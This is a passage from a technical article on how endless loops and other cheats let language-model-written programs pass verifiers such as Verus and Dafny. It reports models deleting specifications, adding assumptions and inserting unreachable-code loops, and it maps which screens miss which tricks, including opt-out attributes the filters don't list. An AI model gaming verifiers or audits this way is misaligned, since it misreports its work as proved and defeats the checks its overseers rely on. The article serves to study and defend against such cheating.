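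It is unclear whether the usual filters would have stopped endless loops. The rules that the paper names check for `assume(false)`, an attribute that exempts code from verification, and trivial preconditions. The prompt for the comparison covers only preconditions and postconditions, which an endless loop leaves unchanged. An endless loop satisfies every specification, so if the exploit model had discovered the trick, the pipeline would have discarded good translations along with bad ones, and the exploit would have become an example for the next round. Instead, the number of accepted translations rose steadily, and the final collection has 247 programs. The exploit model therefore seems to have used endless loops rarely or never, although its only task was to find trivial solutions. This is weak evidence about what models can find, because the prompt steered the model towards short programs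 that return constants.

### An endless loop in place of a proof

The printed example comes from VeruSyn, the system behind *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems*, which appeared in February 2026. VeruSyn produces training data by having a model write both Rust programs and their proofs. The first model was Llama 3.3 70B, trained further on about 10,000 verified programs from an earlier project called SAFE. Verus checked its output, and VeruSyn used the accepted programs to train a second model, which wrote many more. Unlike in AlphaVerus, the accepted programs changed the models' weights.

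According to the paper, models trained in this way are prone to cheat, especially smaller ones, and without filtering they cheat more and more. It gives no figures for this. The most common cheat was to change the specification, for example by deleting the word `ensures` so that the postconditions became preconditions. Another was to add an assumption. The third was to add an endless loop, as in this function, which is slightly shortened here and has its specification in words:

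```
fn rolling_max(numbers: Vec<i32>) -> (result: Vec<i32>)
    ensures
        // result is as long as numbers, and each entry is the
        // largest number up to and including that position
{
    let mut best = i32::MIN;
    let mut result = Vec::new();
    for pos in 0..numbers.len() {
        if numbers[pos] > best { best = numbers[pos]; }
        result.push(best);
    }
    loop { assert(true); }      // the cheat
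    result
}
```

For the input 3, 1, 4, the function should return 3, 3, 4, and the code before the last loop computes that. But the `for` loop has no invariant about `result`, so Verus can't prove afterwards that the list has the right length or entries. A real proof would need invariants stating that `result` has one entry for each number processed so far, that all the entries are correct, and that `best` is the largest number seen.

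The added `loop` makes this work unnecessary. It has no exit, so Verus treats the code after it as unreachable, and the postcondition holds vacuously. An empty loop would have had the same effect as one containing `assert(true)`. The change turned a correct but unproved function into one that passed verification but could never return.

### Why comparing specifications missed the loop

VeruSyn's first defence against cheating checks whether the model has changed a program's specifications. A parser turns the original program and the model's version into syntax trees. For each function in the original, the checker looks for a function with the same name in the new version and computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of each specification. The hash of each part of the tree depends on the hashes of the parts inside it, so any edit to a specification changes its hash. The checker rejects the program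 if a function is missing or if the two hashes differ.

This catches a deleted `ensures`, but the algorithm hashes only specifications, not function bodies. The endless loop doesn't change the specification of `rolling_max`, so the two hashes match. The second defence searches for newly added markers of unproved assumptions, such as `assume`, `admit` and `external_body`, and the loop contains none of them.

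The checker couldn't also hash the function bodies, because the model is supposed to add invariants and assertions there. But it could remove the proof annotations and compare the remaining executable code with the original. *TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues, 2026) uses a check of this kind, which would expose an added loop. VeruSyn's prompt for proof generation tells the model not to modify the code, but neither of the two defences enforces that instruction.

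Comparing executable code won't reveal an endless loop that was already in the original program, because the code in the two versions will match. This could happen in part of VeruSyn's pipeline, where the model first writes a plain Rust program and then repeats it with a proof.

Since 2025, Verus has by default required a decreases clause for executable loops. No termination measure exists for `loop { assert(true); }`, so Verus now rejects it even when there is no original to compare it with.

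Verus's `exec_allows_no_decreases_clause` attribute, which switches off the requirement for a `decreases` clause, could still let an endless loop through. It isn't among the forbidden markers that the VeruSyn paper names. A model could even attach it to a new, endless helper function, which the comparison of specifications would miss because it covers only the functions in the original program.

### Updating 7.7 million programs

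VeruSyn had collected 7.7 million verified programs when Verus introduced the new rule. The pipeline sent programs that failed under the new release to another model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, with instructions to add decreases clauses and replace the names of two libraries that Verus had reorganised. It then ran the new Verus and the anti-cheating checks on the results. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* reports that 6.9 million programs remained.

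The missing 0.8 million may include programs that always stop. Such a program would also have dropped out if Qwen couldn't find a measure for it, put the clause in the wrong place, or altered the specification while rewriting. Other incompatible changes in Verus could have broken it too. The paper doesn't break the losses down by cause, so the figure can't be read as a count of endless programs.

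It does break them down by the way the programs were produced:

| How the model produced the programs | Verified before the update (millions) | Verified after (millions) | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing freely | 6.3 | 5.8 | 8% |
| Following examples based on the Verus tutorial | 1.4 | 1.1 | 21% |

The paper rounds its figures to the nearest 100,000, so the percentages are rough. One explanation for the higher loss among tutorial-based programs is that they were meant to cover as many Verus features as possible, which probably exposed them to more changes between releases. A higher rate of cheating would also produce this pattern, but nothing in the table favours that explanation.

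The missing 0.8 million isn't a firm upper limit on the number of endless programs either. An endless program could have survived if Qwen added the attribute that switches off the requirement, or if it deleted the loop and found a real proof. Deleting the loop would be a proper repair, but the original endless program would still be left out of the count.

### Data certified under the old rule

*Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* reports that SAFE generated proofs for about 21,000 small Rust programs from the CodeNet benchmark, and that Verus accepted about 10,000 of them. SAFE's dataset is older than the new default, so these results establish only partial correctness and are not evidence that the programs terminate.

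There is no published evidence that SAFE's data contains endless loops. SAFE started from existing Rust programs, so its models had less opportunity to introduce one than VeruSyn's models, which wrote programs from scratch. But a model that adds proof annotations can also add a loop, as `rolling_max` shows. Any endless loops in SAFE's data would also have been in the training material for VeruSyn's first model.

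Running the current Verus on the old programs wouldn't by itself show whether models used endless loops, because Verus now rejects loops without decreases clauses by default, even if they stop. At least 45.9% of SAFE's programs have loop invariants, and therefore loops. Some AlphaVerus programs omit the clause harmlessly. For example, one removes duplicates from a sorted list with a loop that stops when it has counted up to the list's length, but Verus would now reject it.

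A useful audit would therefore add measures wherever possible, as VeruSyn's update did, and then examine the programs that still fail. For SAFE, one could also compare each program's executable code with the CodeNet original and look for new loops. VeruSyn's rejected programs would be a good place to search for more examples like `rolling_max`, because they should include any endless loops that the update didn't remove.

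AlphaVerus' collection of 247 translations is small enough for people to read in full, which would be worthwhile because one of the translations printed in the paper has the wrong specification. The Dafny original defines a sequence that starts at 0. At step n it subtracts n if the previous value is greater than n, and otherwise adds n, so the first five values are 0, 1, 3, 6 and 2. The translation's specification gives the value at n as n(n + 1)/2, which is 10 instead of 2 when n is 4. The filters were supposed to detect changed specifications but missed this one, so they may also have missed some endless loops, which the named rules didn't cover.

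### Telling an exploit from an accident

An endless loop in generated code can be an honest mistake. The faulty binary search in the first section hangs, and somebody could easily write it by accident. Language models make mistakes about termination too. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) gives an example of a loop with two variables, i and j. If i is smaller, the loop swaps them. If i is larger, it sets j to i. If they are equal, it lowers i by 1. Starting from (4, 5), the pair becomes (5, 4), then (5, 5), and then (4, 5) again, so the loop never ends. DeepSeek R1 recognised this, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly assumed that i kept falling. A model that made this mistake while writing its own code would produce an endless loop unintentionally, and a verifier that checks only partial correctness could accept it.

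A missing `decreases` clause is even weaker evidence of cheating. *SkillForge* (2026), a system that generates verified Dafny programs, had a model write a recursive function for the sum of the first n natural numbers. The recursion was correct, but Dafny couldn't prove termination until the function had a `decreases n` clause. Dafny normally guesses this measure, so the first version may have had another defect as well. *ExVerus* (2026), a system for repairing Verus proofs, includes adding and correcting `decreases` clauses in its general repair instructions.

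VeruSyn's evaluation shows how easily a forgotten `decreases` clause can be confused with an attempt to cheat. The prompts for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 included a reminder to write a `decreases` clause for every loop and recursive function. The paper says this was meant to prevent cheating, but the reminder's text is a warning that verification will fail if the models forget the clauses. The reminder isn't evidence that either model had tried to pass verification with an endless loop.

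Some simple tests on the program can help. They give different results for `rolling_max` and the faulty binary search:

| Test | `rolling_max` | Faulty binary search |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the endless loop | The function works, but its proof fails | The function no longer searches |
| Change the postcondition to `false` and verify again without a termination check | Verification still succeeds | Verification fails |
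| Run the function on various inputs | It hangs on all of them | It returns correct answers for some and hangs on others |

The first test is probably the most informative. In `rolling_max`, the endless loop only serves to get the code past the verifier, whereas the loop in the binary search does the searching, and one wrong line prevents it from finishing. The second test works because the binary search's invariants describe a state that could occur when a loop exits, with the two markers at the same position. The verifier can't derive `false` from that state, whereas it can after a loop that has no exit.

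These tests can't establish why a model wrote the loop. The seemingly genuine search for a proper factor of 7 also never terminates, because its exit condition is arithmetically impossible, so a sufficiently capable prover could derive `false` after it too. But a model might write that search by mistake, because it failed to account for 7 being prime.

Evidence about the model's behaviour across many tasks would help more. If endless loops were mistakes, they should appear about as often in easy proofs as in hard ones, provided the code is equally difficult to write. Exploits should be more common when a proof is hard or the specification is impossible, and should tend to appear after ordinary attempts have failed. The model might also write in its reasoning that the code after the loop is unreachable, which would be strong evidence of an exploit, although the absence of such a statement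 would prove little.

Researchers can look for endless loops in existing logs. VeruSyn recorded Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning and every version of a program that the model submitted to Verus. Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues (2025) released the logs of all the models they tested in *VeruSAGE-Bench*. Those models were instructed not to change executable code. An endless loop in an intermediate version would be informative even if the model later removed it.

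In a pipeline such as AlphaVerus, an accidental endless loop can become an exploit. The model may write the first one by mistake, but the pipeline keeps it as an example because it passes verification, and the model can then copy it in later rounds.

### Opt-outs and newer models

Under today's defaults, a model would usually have to opt out of the termination check to use an endless loop. It could do this by adding `exec_allows_no_decreases_clause` in Verus or `decreases *` in Dafny. Nobody seems to have published an example or a count of models doing either to get a false specification accepted.

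The two documented cases don't fill this gap. AlphaVerus used a model from 2024. The VeruSyn paper doesn't identify the model that wrote the loop in `rolling_max`, but it associates cheating particularly with smaller models further trained on proofs. A frontier model from 2026 might be able to evade a verifier in more ways, but it can also find more real proofs, so evasion is necessary less often.

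Strelbytska and colleagues tested eleven models in 2026, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol-pro, using a Verus release from April. Opus 5 solved 99.3% of VerusBench, a set of 150 short verification tasks, so a trick could have added almost nothing to its score. Their other tasks couldn't have revealed endless executable loops, because the models had to fill in only a proof function, which is ghost code, and Verus requires ghost code to terminate. The paper's examples of cheating involve `admit`, `assume`, `external_body` and axioms, and none involves termination.

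Impossible specifications would better test whether such models opt out of termination checking, because no real proof can succeed. In Dafny, the test would also have to let the model edit method signatures, since a method that uses `decreases *` must declare it in its signature.

The lack of published cases for Verus and Dafny doesn't show whether models have used Lean's `partial` as a loophole. But `partial` is less useful for getting an easy proof, because an endless `partial` function usually meets almost no specification.

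## How do benchmarks and training rewards screen for non-termination?

The extra loop in `rolling_max` passed because VeruSyn checked for changed specifications and forbidden words, and the loop involved neither. Benchmarks and training systems can exclude such a program by requiring a termination measure, comparing the executable code with an original, or running the program to see whether it finishes. These checks mostly exist for other reasons, so finding out whether a benchmark excludes endless loops usually requires reading its rules and checking its verifier's defaults.

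### Searching for forbidden constructs

Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) present VeriContest, a benchmark of 1,006 programming-contest problems with solutions in Rust. To keep out fake proofs, they run Verus with the `--no-cheating` flag. They say it blocks `assume`, `admit`, `external_body` and `assume_specification`, all of which make Verus accept something without proof.

An endless loop needs none of the four. Current versions of Verus reject one anyway because it has no decreases clause, but a model could get around this by adding the attribute `exec_allows_no_decreases_clause`. Xie and colleagues don't list that attribute, and it's unclear from their description whether the flag rejects it. The flag might reject the attribute because it skips a check, or allow it because Verus doesn't promise that executable functions terminate, so a function that uses it can still meet the guarantee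 that Verus gives. Running Verus with the flag on the endless `helper` from the second section would show which is true. Benchmark designers can avoid depending on the answer by searching for the attribute itself, including at the top of the crate.

The same list of forbidden words protects some languages better than others. The vericoding benchmark, for example, has 12,504 tasks in Dafny, Verus and Lean. If a filter looks only for assumptions and unfinished proofs, an endless loop in Dafny still needs `decreases *`, which appears in the signature. In Verus, the loop needs an attribute that doesn't appear in the function's callers. In Lean, it needs a keyword such as `partial`, which barely helps a model if the theorem to prove is separate from the function's return type. So Lean's own rules do most of the screening in VERINA, a set of 189 Lean problems, as long as the tasks keep the postcondition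 out of the return type.

### Running the code under a time limit

VeriContest also runs the programs that models write. A program must give the right output on every test and finish each one within a second. The tests come from generators written by a language model. They average 246.4 per problem and cover 99.6% of the lines in the reference solutions. In the hardest task, the model gets only an English description and must write the specification, the code and the proof. The code must pass the tests, and Verus must accept the proof. GPT-5.5 did best, solving 68 of the 1,006 problems (6.76%).

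A time limit catches `rolling_max` and almost certainly the faulty binary search, since both hang on ordinary inputs. It works regardless of the verifier's version or the attributes the model has added. It also rejects programs that are merely slow, but that matters little in a programming contest.

The weakness of testing is that a program may hang only on inputs nobody tried. A model could even use this to avoid a difficult proof while passing every test. Here is a routine for the whole-number square root from the first section:

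```
r := guess(x)
if r*r <= x and x < (r+1)*(r+1)
  then return r
  else loop forever
```

`guess` can be any method of finding the root, and it needs no proof that it works. The postcondition holds in the first branch because the program has just checked it, and the second branch never returns. If `guess` is always right, the program is correct and always stops, although nobody has proved that it does. If `guess` is wrong on some untested input, the program hangs on that input. The program leaves the specification unchanged and contains no assumptions, so a verifier that checks only partial correctness would accept it. There seems to be no published example of a model writing such a program.

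### Why fixed code leaves less room

VeriContest has a separate proof task in which the model receives the specification and the finished code and may add only proof. Xie and colleagues reject any output that changes the specification or the code. The cheat in `rolling_max` would fail this check because the added loop is executable code. The model can still add lemmas and other ghost code, but Verus requires those to terminate. The 849 tasks in VeruSAGE-Bench also require only proofs.

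The code that the model receives could itself run forever, but this is unlikely in VeriContest, whose solutions all passed the contest sites' own tests. At most, a model that got the attribute past the checks could skip the termination measure for a loop that does stop. That would leave the proof incomplete, but it wouldn't make a working program hang.

When the model writes both the code and the proof, there is no original code to compare its code with. These are also the tasks where a way around the proof would help the model most. GPT-5.5 wrote correct code from a description for 97.51% of the problems, but when it was given correct code and a correct specification, it could write the proof for only 13.82%.

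The table applies each screen to three programs that a partial-correctness verifier would accept.

| Screen | `rolling_max` with the added loop | Faulty binary search | Square root with a runtime check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for `assume`, `admit` and similar constructs | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Compare the specification with the original | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Compare the executable code with an original | Catches it | Misses it if the original has the same bug | Catches it if the original has no such check |
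| Run tests under a time limit | Catches it | Catches it if a test has a target above the first element | Misses it unless `guess` fails a test |
| Require a termination measure | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it |

Requiring a termination measure is the only screen that catches all three, but a model may be able to waive the requirement. In Dafny, comparing specifications can reveal the waiver, and a training system from October 2026 detects it this way.

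### A reward that counts proof obligations

In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. They write that other such systems for program verifiers, including one from Max Tan (2026), reward the verifier's verdict. With this reward, an endless loop earns full marks if the verifier accepts it and nothing if it doesn't. Ma and colleagues wanted a reward that could also distinguish between failed attempts, because a model learns nothing from a batch of attempts that all score zero.

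In their code generation task, the model gets a specification that it may not change and writes the code and its proof. It has up to 20 turns to run the verifier, read the errors, execute the program and submit versions, and the best submission counts. Executing the program does not directly affect the score. Verification has a time limit of 30 seconds for Dafny and 90 for Nagini, a verifier for Python, but this limits only the search for a proof, not how long the program itself can run.

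The reward sorts the verifier's obligations into five categories. For each category c, N is the number of obligations the task requires, which the system fixes in advance, and e is the number of failures the verifier reports. The share proved is

r = max(0, N − e) / N,

and the obligation ratio is the weighted average of these shares over the categories with N above zero. For code generation, postconditions have a weight of 1, preconditions and safety checks (such as array bounds) 0.5 each, and loop invariants and termination 0.25 each.

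The final score starts from this ratio. It rises by 2 only if the verifier accepts the whole program and an integrity audit finds nothing wrong. It falls by 1 if the audit finds that the model has altered the specification, and by 3 if it finds that the model has used an assumption or a similar construct instead of a proof.

Training with this reward raised a 35-billion-parameter model's solve rate on held-out DafnyBench tasks from 66.1% to 93.5%. With the same setup but a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the model reached 71.0%.

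### What an endless loop would earn

Suppose the model submits `while true { }` as the body of a Dafny method, without `decreases *`. Dafny rejects the program, so there is no bonus. But the only failure is in termination, because the postconditions hold vacuously after a loop with no exit. If the task has obligations in all five categories and one of them is a single termination obligation, the ratio is

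(1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0) / 2.5 = 0.9.

If only postconditions and termination count, an endless loop scores 1 / 1.25 = 0.8. An honest attempt that terminates but has only two of its three postconditions proved would score (2/3 + 0.25) / 1.25, or about 0.73. The low weight on termination therefore makes an endless loop a good way to earn partial credit.

The weight may not apply in code generation. Ma and colleagues count the required obligations by verifying the specification with all bodies removed. A program without bodies has no loops or recursive calls, so it will usually have no termination obligations, and termination drops out of the average. The endless loop would then score 1, the highest score an unverified program can get.

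One of the episodes they print shows the same thing happening with invariants. The task was to find the first two elements of an unsorted array that add up to a target. The model's first attempt moved two markers, i and j, towards each other, which works only for sorted arrays. It gave the loop an invariant that included i < j, which was also the loop's guard. Dafny therefore treated the code after the loop as unreachable and accepted even an `assert false` there. It reported four invariant failures and nothing else, and the obligation ratio was 1. Two turns later, the model wrote a correct search without the necessary invariants, and this scored only 0.667, because some postconditions were now unproved. (A second model, trained only to write proof annotations, then completed the proof, which raised the score to 3.)

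Training scores each attempt relative to others at the same task, so it favors an endless loop if nearly all the others fail and disfavors it once enough of them verify, because verified attempts score close to 3. Endless loops don't affect the reported success rates, which count only programs that pass both the verifier and the audit. But Ma and colleagues don't report termination failures separately, so their results don't show whether models learned to write endless loops for problems they couldn't solve. Giving no credit for postconditions in a routine whose loops fail their own checks could remove the incentive.

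### Why `decreases *` fails the audit

To get the bonus, the model would have to make Dafny accept the loop. If the model writes `decreases *` on the loop, Dafny requires the same clause on the method that contains it. The audit compares the method's specification, which includes its signature, preconditions, postconditions and termination measure. Adding the clause to the method changes that specification, so the audit rejects the program.

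Without Dafny's rule, the audit might well have ignored a `decreases *` that appeared only on a loop, because it lets the model write loop termination measures as proof annotations. Moving the loop into a new helper method doesn't avoid the problem, because the helper's callers need the mark too, up to a method whose specification the model can't change.

| Submission for a Dafny code generation task | Does Dafny accept it? | Score |
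|---|---|---|
| Correct code with a full proof | Yes | 3 |
| Endless loop without `decreases *` | No | About 0.8 to 1 |
| Endless loop with `decreases *` on the loop and method | Yes | 0 |
| No submission | – | −1.5 |
| `assume false`, with the specification unchanged | Yes | −2 |

The scores for endless loops come from the published formula, not from recorded attempts. Because of the audit, opting out scores worse than leaving the termination error in place.

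Two gaps remain in Dafny. First, if a task's specification already has `decreases *`, the model can use it freely and an endless loop would score 3. DafnyBench consists of programs that people wrote, and some may include it, but the paper gives no count. Second, two attributes relax termination checking for traits from other modules without needing `decreases *`. The audit could catch them only through its list of forbidden constructs, which covers directives that exclude code from verification but doesn't name these attributes.

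The comparison also restricts honest programs. A recursive solution may need an explicit termination measure on the given method. Adding one appears to count as changing the specification, so the model must either rely on the measure Dafny infers or move the recursion into a helper.

Untrained models failed the audit in 10% to 45% of their DafnyBench submissions, depending on model size. The largest model's failure rate fell to nearly zero during training. Ma and colleagues don't say how many of the failures involved `decreases *`.

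### An endless search in a published transcript

The previous section suggested using impossible specifications to test whether models opt out of termination checking. One of the printed DafnyBench episodes comes close to such a test. Its method `q` takes x and y, where y − x > 2, and must return a whole number whose square lies strictly between them. No such number exists for x = 4 and y = 8, since 2² = 4 and 3² = 9.

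The model worked this out, wrote `assume false` as the body and submitted it. Dafny accepted the program. The audit rejected it both for the assumption and for a missing part of the specification, so it scored −3. In the next turn, the model considered whether some other assumption might get past the audit and drafted this body, slightly tidied here:

```
var z := 0;
while z*z <= x || z*z >= y
  decreases y - x
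{ z := z + 1; }
assume x < z*z < y;
```

This is the same kind of search as the one for a proper factor of 7, so the negated guard already gives the postcondition and the `assume` is unnecessary. The loop never ends for 4 and 8. Dafny would have rejected the loop because the measure y − x stays the same on every pass.

The model never submitted this version because it ran out of space while reasoning. It probably overlooked that the loop alone would establish the postcondition, since it also added the assumption. The printed parts of its reasoning don't mention `decreases *` either, so this isn't a clear attempt to exploit non-termination. But it shows how easily a model can arrive at an endless search when a specification is impossible, and in this case only the termination check blocked it.

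### Do SWE-Proof programs have to terminate?

The second training suite, *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026), contains 500 real problems reported in open-source Python projects, each with a formal specification, a reference implementation and a proof. The training system uses the version written for Nagini, a different verifier.

Ma and colleagues don't say whether Nagini requires a termination proof for ordinary functions. The available evidence suggests that it requires one only if the specification asks for it:

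- In a specification that *SWE-Proof* prints, termination appears as a precondition, `Requires(MustTerminate(1))`, which would be unnecessary if Nagini always checked it.
- The same paper reports that 443 of the 500 Nagini programs state an explicit termination measure, so 57 don't. It also refers to the limits of "a partial-correctness logic".
- In one training episode, the model had to annotate a loop that reverses a list. Nagini accepted the loop with four invariants and no measure, in a function whose specification doesn't mention termination.

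The last point isn't conclusive, because the loop counts down to zero and Nagini might have found the measure itself, as Dafny would.

If termination is optional, the 443 programs with termination measures are reassuring only if the training tasks keep those measures, and it isn't clear that they do. Neither of the two SWE-Proof functions printed in the training paper has a termination requirement in its specification. Both may be among the 57 programs without measures, but the training pipeline also removes termination measures when it strips out proof annotations. This is harmless in Dafny, which requires a termination proof anyway, but in Nagini it could remove the obligation to prove termination. *SWE-Proof* reports an average of 6.8 preconditions per program and the training paper reports 4.5, so the training version may lack some requirements that the released one has.

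SWE-Proof's own procedures offer more protection. While the benchmark was being built, language-model auditors tried to write incorrect programs that would satisfy each specification. An endless loop is the simplest such program, and any specification it satisfied had to be revised. This may be why most of the specifications mention termination. In the strictest evaluations, the model must also submit a patch for the real project. The patch must pass the project's tests, and at least two of three auditors must agree that it matches the verified program. The code generation task used for training has neither requirement.

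### The rise from 56.3% to 100%

Training raised the 35-billion-parameter model's success rate on SWE-Proof code generation from 56.3% to 100%. If a specification doesn't require termination, `while True: pass` would satisfy it without altering the specification or using a forbidden construct, and would score 3. On tasks with such specifications, a perfect result establishes only partial correctness.

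Other results make it unlikely that the model relied on endless loops. Ma and colleagues tested the same trained model on HumanEval-Nagini, a set of short programming tasks for the same verifier, and it solved 54.4%. A model that had learned to use endless loops could have solved nearly all of them, unless their specifications require termination. On SWE-Proof, the second model, which writes proof annotations, also helped substantially, and the success rate without it was 87.5%. An endless loop needs no annotations, so a model that used one would have had little need for this help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 reached 95.4% and 97.3% without this training, which suggests that a capable model can solve most of the tasks without endless loops.

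The figures are less exact than they look. According to the paper, the evaluation covers all 109 held-out tasks, but no whole number out of 109 gives 56.3% or 87.5%. Both would fit a sample of 32, as 18 and 28 successes. If the sample was that small, a model with a true success rate of 95% would still have about a 19% chance of a perfect score. The paper also reports the best checkpoint from each run, which makes a perfect score more likely.

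Running the trained model's final programs under a time limit would show directly whether any of them hang on the inputs tested. Nagini programs are ordinary Python once the annotations are removed, and *SWE-Proof* includes test harnesses that run such programs against the real project's code on generated inputs.

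## How well can termination be proved automatically?

Requiring a termination measure was the only screen in the previous section that caught all three endless programs. But it also makes the verifier reject programs that do stop if nobody can prove it. The number of such rejections depends on how often a tool or a language model can find the proof. For small programs with a single loop, they now succeed more than nine times in ten, for a few cents per program. There is much less evidence about large programs.

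### What the halting problem rules out

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will stop. To see why, suppose that a routine `halts` could always give the right answer, and consider a program that passes its own text to it:

```
program contrary:
  if halts(the text of contrary)
    then loop forever
    else stop
```

If `halts` answers yes, the program loops forever. If it answers no, the program stops. Both answers are wrong, so `halts` can't exist.

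Because the halting problem is undecidable, no method can decide termination correctly for every program. A method that sometimes returns "unknown" can still be right whenever it does answer, and undecidability doesn't limit how rare the unknowns can be among programs that people write.

Verifiers usually have to prove that a program stops on all inputs, which is harder than proving it for one input. If a program stops on a given input, running it will eventually confirm this. Raad, Vanegue and O'Hearn (2024) note in *Non-termination Proving at Scale* that no procedure can confirm termination for every program that stops on all inputs, or non-termination for every program that fails to stop on some input.

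The theorem is less of an obstacle for generated code, because the model that has to prove termination also writes the program. It can write a loop with a simple counter and rewrite the loop if the proof fails.

### Guessing a measure and checking it

A termination measure that a tool finds is usually called a ranking function. Every deterministic program that always stops has one, namely the number of steps it still has to run. But that is no help until someone can express it, or some other falling quantity, in terms of the program's variables. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, illustrate the search with this loop, where x and y can start as any integers:

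```
while x > 0
{ x := x - y;  y := y + 1 }
```

While y is negative, x grows. But y rises by 1 on each pass, and once it is positive, x falls until the loop stops. (The example ignores integer overflow.)

Traditional tools start with a template such as ax + by + c and use a constraint solver to look for values of a, b and c that make it a valid measure. Each pass of this loop lowers the expression by ay − b. If a isn't zero, that amount is negative for some values of y, so the expression rises. If a is zero, b has to be negative for the expression to fall, but then by + c drops below zero as y grows, possibly long before the loop ends. No values work, so the tool has to try another template.

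A language model can propose the form of the measure as well as the numbers. Li and colleagues' system, RAINFALL, marks four places in the program where the model may add code. The model fills them with variables that record the measure before and after each pass, and with assertions that the measure behaves as it should.

In the RAINFALL example, the model proposes the two-phase measure (−y, x − 2). In a phased measure, the first component falls until it is negative, and then the second starts to fall. RAINFALL checks the measure with UAutomizer, an automatic verifier, which finds a counterexample at x = 1 and y = 1. The loop makes another pass from these values, but both components are already −1, so the measure doesn't cover that pass. RAINFALL sends the counterexample to the model, which changes x − 2 to x, and the check succeeds.

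The same fault shows up on the sixth pass of a run that starts with x = 1 and y = −2:

| Pass | x | y | −y | x − 2 | (1 − y)² + 2x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −2 | 2 | −1 | 11 |
| 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | −2 | 1 | 7 |
| 6 | 1 | 3 | −3 | −1 | 6 |
| Loop stops | −2 | 4 | −4 | −4 | 5 |

The values are those before each pass. On the sixth pass −y and x − 2 are both negative, whereas x is still 1.

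The last column shows a different solution. *Feedback & Synthesis in LLM-Assisted Termination Proofs* (Medley and Manolios, 2026) proves termination for a recursive function that is almost the same loop with the sign of y reversed. Translated to this loop, its measure is (1 − y)² + 2x, which falls by exactly 1 on every pass. A linear template cannot produce this measure. It would also be valid in a Dafny `decreases` clause, which compares lists lexicographically and has no phases.

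### Why a wrong guess does no harm

The model's wrong guess required one extra query but couldn't have led to a false proof, because a measure counts only once the checker has accepted it. In *Leveraging LLMs for Program Verification*, Kamath, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) call this method guess-and-check and point out that its soundness comes entirely from the checking. The guess can therefore come from a language model, a constraint solver or random choice.

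However, the checker has to test the right claims about the right program. Li and colleagues show one attempt in which the model changed `x := x - y` to `x := x - 1`, which made x a valid measure, but for a different loop from the original. In another, the model left out the assertion that the second component falls, and an endless loop could have satisfied the remaining assertions. RAINFALL therefore compares the code with the original and looks for missing assertions before it runs UAutomizer. On 170 test programs, the comparison reported 3 errors, the search for missing assertions 16, and UAutomizer 5.

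Dafny and Verus generate the necessary assertions from the `decreases` clause, so a model can't omit one. The model could still change the program undetected unless someone compares the code with the original.

Tools that search for proofs can also produce faulty ones. *termCOMP ’26* (Frohn, 2026), a set of slides on the results of the annual Termination Competition, lists a faulty termination proof from AProVE, a long-established tool. This is a reason to have a separate program check the finished proof, whether a person or a tool produced it.

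### How many programs can the tools prove?

Kamath and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 281 C programs, each with one loop. Their system, Loopy, asked the model for measures and supporting invariants and checked them with Frama-C. When the prompt only defined a ranking function, Loopy proved that 133 programs terminate. Further prompts that explained lexicographic and phased measures raised this to 181, or 64%. UAutomizer, which doesn't use a language model, proved 236. Together they proved 255, 19 more than UAutomizer alone, so the model was already useful in 2024, but mainly as a supplement.

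Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with a newer model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. They used 358 terminating C programs with one loop each. Of these, 188 came from Loopy's collection, after duplicates were removed, and 170 came from another collection that partly overlaps with it. Each tool had 30 minutes per program, and those using DeepSeek could query it up to six times.

| Tool | How it looks for a proof | Programs proved (of 358) |
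|---|---|---|
| RAINFALL | Language model, with the checker's errors as feedback | 333 |
| Loopy | Language model, without feedback | 314 |
| PROTON | Mainly bounded model checking, plus a small language model | 311 |
| UAutomizer | Automata and logical constraints | 283 |
| AProVE | Translation into simpler systems of integer rules | 282 |

Loopy's success rate on its own collection rose from 64% with GPT-4 to 87% with DeepSeek. Removing duplicates probably explains little of this increase, because UAutomizer's rate rose only from 84% to 89%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the newer model, although the two studies also allowed different numbers of queries.

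RAINFALL proved 302 programs with its first query and 321 within two. Combined with PROTON, it proved 346, or 97%. On the collection of 170 programs, RAINFALL cost an average of 1.5 cents per program with DeepSeek and 9 cents with GPT-5.5, which proved two more programs. At DeepSeek's price, attempting a million such programs would cost about $15,000.

DeepSeek still failed on nine of the 170 programs, but for three of them it had found a valid measure that the checker, UAutomizer, couldn't confirm within 60 seconds. With a ten-minute limit and help from GPT-5.5, RAINFALL could prove termination for at least 167 of the programs, and PROTON proved it for the other three.

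These programs are small, though, and all were known to terminate. SV-COMP's *15th Competition on Software Verification* (2026) is a broader test, with 2,146 C programs in its termination category, 800 of which can run forever. PROTON won with 3,368 of 3,734 possible points, ahead of UAutomizer with 2,616 and AProVE with 2,077. Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*, explain that a correct answer of "terminates" earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 32, which discourages guessing.

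The results were very different on 215 termination tasks from Linux device drivers, which SV-COMP scores in another category. PROTON got only 37 of 257 possible points, and UAutomizer got 201. A tool's success on small test programs is therefore a poor predictor of its success on real software.

### Dividing the work between a model and a prover

Medley and Manolios tested how well language models can prove that recursive functions terminate in ACL2s, a theorem prover that, like Lean, requires functions to terminate. They gave two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-32B, 42 functions from a university course and past termination competitions. The better model, gpt-oss-120b, proved termination for 70% of the course functions and 93% of the competition functions. ACL2s's own analysis did so for 65% and 63%, respectively.

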